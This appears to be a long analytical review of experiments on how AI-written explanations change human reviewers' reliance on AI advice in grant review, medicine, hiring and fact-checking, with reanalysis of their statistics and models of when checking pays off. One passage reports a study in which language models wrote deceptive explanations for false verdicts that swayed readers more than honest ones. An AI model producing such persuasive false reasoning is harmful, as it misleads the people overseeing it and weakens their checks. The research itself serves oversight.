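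The second version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), stays closer to these numbers. It reports that both AI conditions outperformed unaided reviewers and that narratives did not improve quality further, although people complied with them more. The "paradox" of the title is that explanations, which organisations add to help people supervise an AI, made people follow it more. The abstract also mentions "concerning evidence" that narratives may lead reviewers to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

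According to the same abstract, AI advice made reviewers "19%" more likely to agree with the AI. This almost certainly means 19 percentage points. In the first version, agreement rose from 54% without AI to between 73% and 75% with it, whereas a 19% increase would have brought it only to about 64%.

The 2026 version, as Wright and Okoone describe it, makes the strongest claim, that black-box advice improved decisions and narratives did not. The researchers now had a panel of four experts decide which proposals should have advanced. By that standard, narratives led reviewers to let through fewer weak proposals but reject "substantially" more good ones. Neither Wright nor Okoone reports how large that increase was.

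Reviewers can follow the AI more often without their decisions getting better or worse. In 100 decisions about proposals that the AI rejected on subjective grounds, narratives produced about 12 more rejections than black-box advice. If the AI was right about half of those 12, reviewers made six more correct rejections and six more wrongful ones, so their accuracy stayed the same. Narratives made these decisions worse overall only if the AI was wrong about more than half of the 12.

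The 2025 and 2026 conclusions may also be closer than they sound. Saying that black-box advice improved quality and narratives didn't can mean that the first improvement just reached statistical significance and the second just missed it. Only a direct comparison between the two AI conditions can show that the written reasons did harm, and that comparison is inconclusive in the first version's ratings. The finding that narratives brought no gain over black-box advice is better supported. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) likewise found no meaningful change in accuracy when they added narratives to a bare AI prediction.

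Even if accuracy stayed the same, the shift towards wrongful rejections could matter to MIT Solve. If a weak proposal gets through the first round, an outside judge can still turn it down, though reading it takes some time. A good proposal that a reviewer rejects is out of the competition, and outside an experiment nobody is likely to find out that it was good. However, the unaided reviewers passed 68% of the proposals, far more than MIT Solve wanted to send on.

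### Productive overrides and the missing check

The 2026 version attributes the harm to a fall in productive overrides. In a passage Wright quotes, narratives are said to suppress these overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". On this account, a reviewer with black-box advice has to check the application to settle any doubt about the verdict, while one with a fluent rationale feels that she already understands the verdict and doesn't check.

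The first version's figures alone make the first half of this plausible. Reviewers overrode 56% of the AI's subjective rejections when they got black-box advice and 44% when they got narratives. If some of those rejections were wrong, productive overrides very probably fell too.

But productive overrides will fall whenever people follow advice more, even if they are no worse at telling good advice from bad. To establish that narratives weaken judgement, the researchers would have to show that overrides of wrong advice fell by more than overrides of right advice. The press reports don't give those two rates.

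The experiment also didn't record reviewers' initial judgements, so some of the overrides may come from reviewers who never looked at the advice. Several reviewers suggested in interviews that people should form an opinion before seeing the AI's.

The 2025 abstract describes the mechanism a little differently. It reports that reviewers agreed with the AI more when its narratives were persuasive and when they were consistent across the five criteria, and suggests that people used coherence as a shortcut for judging whether the advice was sound. Coherence is weak evidence here because the same model wrote all five rationales from the same application, so a single error about the project could be repeated consistently in all of them.

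Tracking software recorded reviewers' mouse activity in three of the four groups, all except MIT Solve's own staff. In principle, this could show whether reviewers given narratives checked less. The analysis in the paper's first version uses only total clicks per proposal, and the results are much less clear than the abstract suggests.

The number of clicks and the time reviewers took hardly differed between the conditions. If narratives had simply made reviewers do less, clicks, time or both should have fallen. But reviewers could still have read the AI's rationales in place of some of the application. Five rationales of 200 words take about four minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and reviewers had two and a half minutes for everything, so anyone who read much of the AI's text had less time for the application. The click count doesn't show whether this happened, because it combines clicks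 on the application with clicks on the rationales.

According to the abstract, deeper engagement with the AI's objective rejections "led to more overrides", especially with narratives. The table behind this claim uses a linear model of how the chance of passing a proposal changes with the number of clicks (although the paper's text interprets the coefficients as odds). About 2.7 times as many clicks went with a 39-point lower chance of passing one of these proposals among unaided reviewers, and an 11-point lower chance among reviewers with narratives. So even reviewers with narratives overrode the AI slightly less often when they clicked more. The table does show that the two groups' decisions became more alike as clicks increased. That fits the idea that people who look harder are less influenced by the AI, but it is a weaker result than the one in the abstract.

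On subjective rejections, black-box reviewers who clicked more were more likely to reject. Lane and colleagues think these reviewers were investigating why the AI had objected, while those with narratives could rely on the explanation. But clicking was also associated with rejecting in the narrative condition, and the difference between the two associations is smaller than its standard error. Reviewers also chose how much to click, so they may have clicked more because they already had doubts about a proposal, in which case the doubts explain both the clicks and the rejection.

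It is therefore reasonable to hypothesize that a written rationale replaces checking, but the first version's mouse data neither confirm this nor rule it out. A better test would measure how long people spend on the passages that would expose a mistake in the AI's reasoning, and whether that time falls when a rationale is on the screen.

### The panel, the model and the session

The claim about wrongful rejections depends on the four experts' opinions about which proposals deserved to advance. Nobody yet knows which projects will improve anyone's health. Four people can also easily split two against two on a subjective question, and the narratives had their effect on the proposals where such a split is likely. The panel's leniency matters too. If the experts would have advanced more proposals than the AI, most of the AI's mistakes were wrongful rejections by definition, and anything that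 made reviewers follow its rejections would increase that kind of error. An AI with a lower threshold would make more of the opposite mistake. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, which reposts a ComputerWorld report, says reviewers also went along with the AI when it approved proposals the experts thought poor.

The model was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo from spring 2024, which is several generations old. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, so following it would do less harm. But it would also write better, and its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot. The experiment can't show which effect matters more. The advice was fixed in advance, so reviewers couldn't question the AI or ask it for the case in favour of a proposal it had rejected. Lane and colleagues suggest that a more interactive system might encourage people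 to think more critically.

The stakes for each reviewer were low. Participants received $15 to $20 or course credit, and with around 62 people judging each proposal, each decision counted for little. In MIT Solve's normal process, two people review each application independently and discuss it if they disagree, so someone who accepts a bad rationale may have to defend it to a colleague. The time limit probably also made reviewers more likely to accept the AI's rationale, since checking it against the application takes longer than reading it. Results could differ in later rounds of a competition, where judges have fewer proposals and more time.

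The experiment also took place in one session of 60 to 90 minutes, which was too short for the effects of long use to appear. People who use an AI for months may learn where it goes wrong and override it more wisely, or they may get used to it and check less.

The experiment did not measure lasting skill. Some reviewers worked alone before they saw any AI advice and others worked alone afterwards, so the researchers could compare the two groups' unaided decisions. The first version of the paper reports only the average difference between the first and second halves of the session. Even a full comparison would show only whether the AI's strictness or mistakes carried over into people's own decisions for the next half hour. The experts had learned to judge proposals long before the session, and an hour with GPT-4 is too short to show whether they would lose that ability.

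## When an explanation helps and when it misleads

People who want AI systems to give reasons usually hope the reasons will expose mistakes. A reviewer who doubts a verdict given without reasons can only redo the work. If the verdict comes with an argument, she may notice that the argument relies on something that isn't in the application, and reject it. Correct advice should also be easier to accept, because its argument will hold up when she checks it.

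Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this hope in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) with three tasks, one of them the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. People with AI advice did better than people or the AI alone, but they did no better when the AI also explained its answers. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

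That experiment predates ChatGPT, and language models now write far more fluent explanations than the systems of 2021 could. Most of the newer experiments use tasks with a known right answer, which makes them easier to interpret than the one at MIT Solve, where the measured quality of a decision depended on a panel's opinion.

### A better average with more misled decisions

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth year at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student answered 15 exam questions that described a patient and asked which of five medicines to prescribe (3,855 decisions in total). The paper calls these decisions diagnoses and often calls the students physicians. For each question, students first divided 100 points among the five medicines according to how likely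 they thought each was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time, and divided the points again. Half saw only the advice, and the other half also saw the model's medical reasoning.

Accuracy in this experiment is the average share of points that students put on the right medicine after seeing the advice.

| | Advice only | Advice with reasons | Difference |
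|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| **AI wrong** | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Reasons made wrong advice more damaging, but the AI was right much more often than it was wrong, so the average still rose:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

Giving people an AI's reasons can improve their average accuracy even if it misleads more of them when the AI is wrong. An organisation that read the data correctly would therefore keep the reasons if it looked only at average accuracy, but remove them if it looked only at the cases where the AI was wrong.

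The same figures show how accurate an AI has to be before its reasons are worth showing. If p is the share of cases in which it is right, the gain and the loss cancel out when

p × 6.3 = (1 − p) × 4.9

which gives p = 4.9 / 11.2, or about 44%. Below that, reasons would lower average accuracy.

This calculation holds the two effects fixed, but they would probably change with the AI's accuracy. People who work with an AI that is wrong half the time may stop believing its reasons, while a better AI may make only mistakes that are hard to spot. The estimate of the loss is imprecise too, with a margin of error from 1.8 to 8.0 points. Even if the gain is exactly 6.3 points, that puts the break-even point anywhere from about 23% to 56%. The calculation also treats every point of accuracy as equally valuable. With an AI that is 73% accurate, the reasons would stop being worthwhile if each point lost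 to wrong advice did about three and a half times as much harm as each point gained from right advice did good.

Students averaged about 71% when the AI gave reasons and about 68% when it didn't. A student who put all 100 points on the AI's recommendation every time would have averaged 73%, so the improvement could come entirely from students following the AI more. The results broken down by first answer suggest that it did. Reasons raised final accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4% when a student's first choice was wrong and the AI was right, but lowered it from 35.7% to 21.3% when the first choice was right and the AI was wrong. These figures are roughly equivalent to relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, although they average points instead of counting choices. Treating them as equivalent gives a d′ of about 0.3 without reasons and 0.4 with them. Reasons made students more willing to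 follow the AI but hardly changed how well they told right advice from wrong.

Khanna and colleagues conclude instead that the AI's reasons impaired students' discernment, because the reasons increased the size of students' revisions nearly three times as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right. But students have more to revise when the AI contradicts them, and wrong advice contradicts a competent student far more often than right advice does. Many students who received right advice had already put most of their points on the medicine the AI recommended.

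The experiment also tested whether showing the AI's uncertainty helps. Half of the students in each group saw probabilities, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities did 6.6 points worse with reasons than without, compared with 3.1 points worse for students who saw a single recommendation. The paper concludes that probabilities make explanations more harmful, but the difference between the two losses is only about one standard error. Even with reasons, students who saw probabilities put 11.6% of their points on the right medicine when the AI was wrong, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single recommendation. However, students who saw probabilities also followed the AI's advice a little less when it was right.

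Some students gained much more than others. Khanna and colleagues split them at the median for first-answer accuracy and for confidence. Confident students with poor first answers gained most, a net 9.9 points. Unsure students with good first answers gained 3.6 points when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, for a net loss of 0.7, which is well within the margin of error. Khanna and colleagues call this group "humble experts", but they were students who scored above the median. The AI's reasons probably did very little for them on average, while making their results depend more on whether the AI was right.

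### Lay people and doctors looking at skin

Khanna and colleagues compared written reasons with no reasons. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written reasons with other kinds of explanation, for both lay people and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and its results match those of the earlier version, according to the summary in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

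The 623 lay participants had no medical training. Each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its diagnosis and how confident it was. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the diagnosis, some saw similar photographs with the same label, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from people's decisions without the AI to their decisions with it.

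| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Compared with the verdict alone, written reasons added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. They therefore break even at an AI accuracy of about 58%, which is higher than the break-even point for the medical students but well below this AI's accuracy of 83%.

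The overall differences between the four formats could be due to chance, and the extra harm from written reasons is only just statistically significant. But the pattern matches the medical students' results. Lay people's average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, still far below the AI's, so they would have done better by accepting every verdict.

Xu and colleagues gave the doctors a harder task. They showed 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs of skin conditions and asked them to type in their three most likely diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The doctors' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the photographs without the AI and for about 33% with it. The AI's answer alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, and the answer with written reasons raised it by 17.7. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the results give no sign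 that the reasons helped doctors find the right diagnosis.

The reasons did seem to help doctors know when they were right. Their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy without the AI, with a correlation of 0.08, but the correlation was 0.49 with written reasons. Knowing this could matter as much as a few points of accuracy to a doctor deciding whether to refer a patient to a dermatologist.

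Xu and colleagues also conclude that the doctors resisted the AI's mistakes, because wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. But their accuracy had very little room to fall, since they got only about one photograph in nine right. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis followed bad advice without lowering her score. The clearer problem in these figures is that the doctors relied on the AI too little. The AI was right on nearly four photographs in five, but the doctors put the right diagnosis first on only one in three. They were more willing to include it somewhere among their three diagnoses, which they did for about 60% of the photographs.

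To find out whether expertise protects people from being misled, the researchers gave 320 medical students the same task as the doctors. They labelled participants "deferential" if they got nothing right when the AI was wrong, and a larger share of the students than of the doctors met this definition. But each participant saw only two or three photographs that the AI got wrong. At the doctors' unaided accuracy, about three in four people would have got all of these wrong without seeing the advice, so the measure can't easily separate deference from lack of skill. Xu and colleagues found that deferential people had been less accurate from the start, but this would be true even if nobody deferred to the AI.

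The order in which people saw the advice mattered less than the paper's abstract suggests. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, and others saw the AI's answer first. According to the abstract, seeing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong, but in the main results, final accuracy was about the same for both orders. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher when the AI's answer came first, but the difference was not statistically significant.

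### When the human knows more than the AI

Reasons can also do harm when they are sensible but leave something out. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) was designed around this case. In the experiment, 752 people recruited online acted as hiring managers. For each candidate, they made a decision alone, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again. Besides the recommendation, one group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The other two groups saw its reasoning, in a short or a long version.

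In the first 20 rounds, both the participants and the AI had the candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. This rating counted for more than either of the others in the formula that determined who should be hired, so participants had good reason to override the AI more often. They did, but less so if they had seen its reasoning.

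| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, rounds 1–20 | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement, rounds 21–40 | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

The last row somewhat overstates the harm. Chen and colleagues report that visible reasoning modestly improved decisions in the first half, when the AI had all the information the participants had. Participants who saw the reasoning therefore started from a higher level, which explains part of their smaller gain. Even so, they agreed with the AI about four points more often in the rounds where they had important information that it lacked.

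A foundation reviewer who has visited a project or worked with its founder is in the same position. The model's paragraph may be a fair summary of the application, but it won't remind her of what she learned on the visit, because the application leaves that out. The participants had no such experience, since they were doing an artificial task with a rating the researchers had just introduced. Chen and colleagues think experts might hold on to their own knowledge more firmly, or defer to the AI more easily if it writes in the jargon of their field.

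### What makes a wrong explanation convincing

People who explain something they are unsure about tend to hesitate and hedge, and listeners use this to judge how far to believe them. Khanna and colleagues argue that language models remove the clue. A model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, but readers still take a good explanation as a sign of a right answer. In their mathematical account, reading an explanation multiplies the odds that a reader gives to the AI's answer:

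odds after reading = odds from the advice alone × exp(λq)

Here q is how good the explanation seems, and λ is how easily explanations sway this reader. Suppose an explanation doubles the odds a reader gives to the AI's answer being right. A reader who thought the answer 60% likely now thinks it 75% likely, while one who was already 95% sure moves only to about 97%. This fits the finding that reasons had the most effect on students who had first chosen a different medicine. If right and wrong answers come with equally good explanations, a reader's odds will rise by the same factor for both.

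The model assumes that last condition, which the experiment did not measure, though the students' confidence is consistent with it. Khanna and colleagues calculated confidence from how far students concentrated their points on one medicine, on a scale from 0.2 to 1. When the AI was wrong, its reasons raised the students' confidence from 0.84 to 0.89.

Written reasons are also easier to take in than other explanations. A person who sees a heat map has to work out what the highlighted patch means, whereas a written explanation states what to look for and what to conclude. Xu and colleagues suggest that reading one can even change what people see, because someone who has just read about an "irregular border" may find one in an ambiguous photograph. GPT-4V rarely invented features in this experiment. More often, it treated a faint or partly present feature as a sign of cancer. In one example,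 the AI mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma and explained that one half didn't match the other. A lay person could see in the photograph that the mole was lopsided and believe that she had checked the diagnosis.

Written explanations were not necessarily less persuasive when they were poor. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and usefulness. Among the low-rated explanations, written ones increased lay people's acceptance of correct verdicts by about 12 points more than heat maps and nine points more than similar photographs. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* says that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, but the published comparison is between poor text and poor pictures, not between poor and good text. DHInsights also describes the poor explanations as intentionally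 bad, but the researchers used what the model produced on its first attempt.

Earlier research on persuasion generally found that longer arguments were more convincing, but Chen and colleagues found no difference between their short and long versions of an explanation. One plausible argument may be enough, since the short version already contained a complete line of reasoning for the recommendation and the long version added two more that supported the same recommendation.

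Marusich and colleagues asked 320 lay people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After each decision they learned whether they had been right, so they could discover that the AI was often wrong. The neutral explanations raised agreement with the AI most clearly. The extremely persuasive ones, which included exaggerated and manipulative language, raised it less, perhaps because people found them suspicious. The calm, professional style that companies normally want from a chatbot may therefore be about as persuasive as deliberately persuasive language. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones, which may be why accuracy didn't improve.

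Readers notice when an argument contradicts itself, which is one of the few faults they can find without knowing anything about the subject. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But they relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or the answer came with sources.

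Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) separated persuasion from truth more completely in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models*. In their experiment, 589 people judged whether news headlines were true after seeing a language model's verdict. Some of the model's explanations were honest, and others argued for a false verdict. The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than the honest ones, perhaps partly because people already judge many headlines correctly, which leaves an honest explanation less to change. The deceptive explanations also increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict without an explanation did. They were deceptive by design, while a model that helps a reviewer normally makes mistakes without being told to mislead her. But the experiment shows that readers can't assume a convincing explanation is true.

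Deceptive explanations were less effective when their logic was invalid, so people had some defence, but only against bad logic. For example, a model might write that projects without a prototype must fail this round, that this project has no prototype, and that it must therefore fail. This argument is valid, but if the application describes a prototype on page six, the reviewer will find the mistake only by reading that page.

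### Reasons that people can check

The best argument for explanations is that they can make an AI's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people in total, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because checking them is as much work as doing the task. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. Overreliance also fell when people could earn more by being right.

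*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) generalizes this, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, however easy it is to understand and however faithfully it describes how the AI works. A faithful account of the model's reasoning may help an engineer, but it won't help the reviewer if she still can't tell whether the conclusion is right. Fok and Weld also think that most decisions are hard to verify whatever the AI writes, which would account for how often explanations have failed to improve them.

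One question in Khanna and colleagues' experiment describes a 68-year-old man who has had a heart attack and has very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. GPT-4o recommends a statin and cites his laboratory results. A student can check those results in seconds, but she can't so easily check that his cholesterol should be treated before his triglycerides, which is the judgement that determines the choice of medicine. Checking the results may make her more confident in the recommendation without showing whether it is right. The same difficulty could explain the result at MIT Solve, where written reasons had a clear effect only on rejections based on subjective criteria.

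How easy a reason is to check also depends on the reader. If an explanation says that a mole has an irregular border, a dermatologist knows how irregular it has to be to be worrying, but a lay person doesn't. Experts should therefore benefit more from explanations, and two studies found that specialists were more accurate with explanations.

In the larger study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2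 percentage points more often than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation, and 12.2 points more often than those without AI.

Some of the 7.2 points may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, the difference was no longer significant, but this comparison used less data. In a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, radiologists still did better with the step-by-step version. Each of these two groups had only 23 or 24 radiologists, so the benefit is plausible but uncertain.

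In Spitzer and colleagues' study, GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped radiologists accept right diagnoses, but there is no sign that it helped them reject wrong ones. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it between 91% and 94% of the time with the reasoning and between 81% and 90% without it. When the diagnosis was wrong, they followed it about 30% of the time with the reasoning and between 25% and 31% without it. Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures fit that explanation less well. Accepting more right advice is still a real benefit, and unlike the lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists apparently didn't also follow more wrong advice.

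The list of five diagnoses had the opposite effect. Radiologists who saw it followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. The lists were only slightly longer than the step-by-step explanations (about 209 words versus 189), so length alone can't explain the difference. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, which discourages doctors from considering others. Doctors routinely draw up such lists themselves to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early, so a familiar format won't necessarily make experts more careful.

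The other study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found a smaller gain. Among dermatologists tracked with dedicated eye-tracking devices, accuracy was 84.0% with the AI's verdict alone and 86.3% with an explanation as well. The margins of error overlap, but the improvement was statistically significant once the researchers added a second group, tracked by webcam. The gain was no larger for more experienced dermatologists, as it might have been if expertise makes explanations easier to check. However, all the participants were specialists and may already have known enough to check what the AI told them.

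## Why people stop checking

An easily checked reason helps only if somebody checks it. A reviewer with forty applications left to read can't check every AI verdict against the file. Most checks would only confirm that the AI was right, and occasionally one would lead her to reject a good verdict. It is therefore sensible to check a good adviser somewhat less often, and a small calculation helps distinguish this from carelessness.

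### What a check is worth

Suppose the AI is right with probability p. When it is wrong, checking catches the mistake with probability d. When it is right, checking leads the reviewer to overturn it anyway with probability f. A wrong decision costs L, and the check itself costs c in time and effort. On average, a check is worth

(1 − p)dL − pfL − c

The first term is the harm she prevents by catching bad advice, and the second is the harm she does by overturning good advice. Checking is worthwhile if the total is positive.

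In this example, she catches half of the AI's mistakes (d = 0.5) and wrongly overturns one in 50 of its correct verdicts (f = 0.02). A wrong decision counts as a loss of 100 and a check as a loss of 4, in any unit the foundation chooses.

| AI accuracy | Bad advice caught | Good advice overturned | Cost of checking | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80%** | +10.00 | −1.60 | −4.00 | +4.40 |
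| **98%** | +1.00 | −1.96 | −4.00 | −4.96 |

The reviewer's skill and the stakes are the same in both rows, but she has fewer errors to find when the AI is better. With these numbers, checking is no longer worthwhile once the AI is right more than about 88% of the time.

When the AI is right 98% of the time, having her check every verdict would make decisions worse even if her time were free, because she would overturn nearly two correct verdicts for every wrong one she caught. So a drop in checking after an upgrade doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

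### When skipping the check is a mistake

The calculation depends on the reviewer's estimate of the AI's accuracy, which may be wrong. If she believes the AI is right 98% of the time and the true figure is 80%, she skips checks that were worth 4.40 each.

She can also misjudge when to check even if she knows the AI's average accuracy. Suppose the AI judges 100 proposals and gets all 90 of the ordinary ones right, but only eight of the ten on engineering. Its overall accuracy is 98%, which suggests that she shouldn't check. Yet a check on an engineering proposal is worth 4.40. She should check only those ten, but she can't identify them from the overall figure.

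A reviewer who stops checking also stops collecting evidence about when the AI fails. People may get better at recognizing those failures than the usual experiments suggest. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* describes a reanalysis that found earlier research too pessimistic about such teams. But people need feedback to learn which advice to distrust, and a foundation rarely finds out what happened to the proposals it rejected.

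The reviewer spends her own time on the check, while a wrongful rejection mostly hurts the applicant. If she feels only a fifth of the harm, L is 20 for her instead of 100, and checking the 80% accurate AI is worth −2.32 to her, although it is still worth 4.40 to everyone together. With these figures, she has to feel nearly half of the harm before checking is in her own interest.

Rare but severe errors are another exception. The formula uses the same L for every mistake, but missing a melanoma is much worse than sending someone with a harmless mole to a specialist. If a wrongful override still counts as a loss of 100, checking the 98% accurate AI is worthwhile again once a missed AI error counts as a loss of about 600. The formula also leaves out any effect checking has on keeping the reviewer in practice.

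### Less effort, but too little deference

After an early and much-cited experiment with recruiters, Dell'Acqua (2022) warned that a better AI can make people careless, and called the problem "falling asleep at the wheel". According to *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people's effort fell so much in response to the AI that they were more accurate overall with a less precise one.

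A more accurate AI can lead to less accurate decisions if people stop checking it. When the reviewer from the example checks an AI that is right 75% of the time, she ends up right 86% of the time. If the foundation then buys an AI that is right 85% of the time and she stops checking, she ends up right 85% of the time. The new AI is 10 percentage points more accurate, which is less than the 11 points her checking had added.

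Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. The latest version of their paper, from August 2026, is the best evidence that people don't simply stop thinking and follow a confident AI. The researchers recruited 1,501 American adults online and asked each of them to judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Beside each statement, people saw a probability that it was true, from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. They also provided a link to a Google search and offered a bonus of 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance to win $20. People learned the right answer after each statement.

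People tried less when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%, and the other measures of effort, such as clicking on the search link, fell similarly. This is roughly what people should do under the formula, since checking a near-certain verdict is unlikely to find an error.

But they didn't follow the AI enough. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often by accepting the answer it rated more likely. They did better than the AI only between those values. At 50%, where the AI's advice was worthless, they were right 62% of the time. Across all the statements they scored 73.5%, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI, because their gains on the uncertain statements and their losses on the confident ones nearly cancelled out.

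So people can look less closely at a case and still override the AI too often. A manager who saw only the time logs would conclude that staff were relying on the AI too much and might tell them to be more sceptical, which would have made these participants perform worse.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to overconfidence. Their analysis suggests that people gave the AI's prediction about the right weight but trusted their own information too much. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. When the researchers reviewed 50 statements, they disagreed with the official label on three and couldn't settle another three, so some people who were certain but marked wrong were probably right. Mislabelled statements could account for a few of the 29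 percentage points, but hardly all of them.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort made people's own information only slightly less accurate. Their model predicted that showing people the AI's probability would still raise accuracy to 73.5%, from 67.3% without any AI. The best arrangement they found let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, for a predicted accuracy of 75.1%. Hiding the AI's probability on those uncertain cases lowered the prediction only to 74.8%. In a second experiment with new participants, accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the model's prediction for every arrangement tested.

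GPT-4o is an old model now. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues show that people can put in less effort without deferring too much to an AI. But their participants saw calibrated probabilities and learned the right answer a few seconds after each decision, which protects people from misjudging an AI. A foundation reviewer rarely gets a calibrated probability and almost never learns the right answer so soon. She usually gets a verdict and a paragraph of explanation, which may be persuasive whether or not the verdict is right.

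### Six questions about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, on what happens when people have no such information and the AI is wrong. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up answers, and its answers were almost always wrong.

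In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI if they wanted to declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added money for some participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, people couldn't avoid seeing the AI's answer because it appeared automatically.

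| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 3, no money** | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| **Experiment 3, money** | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| **Experiment 4, no money** | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| **Experiment 4, money** | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| **Experiment 5, no money** | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| **Experiment 5, money** | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

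Marcoccia and colleagues found that money made people decline slightly more often in all three experiments, whether or not they had AI, though half of the six increases could be due to chance. They had expected this, but they had also expected AI to weaken the effect, and they found no sign that it did. Money had a clearer effect on how people used the AI. When people could choose, money made them ask for its answer less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the fourth experiment), and in all three experiments people with AI got more answers right when money was at stake. So they could do better when they had a reason to, as the formula would suggest, though ten cents is a very small L and they were still far behind the people without AI.

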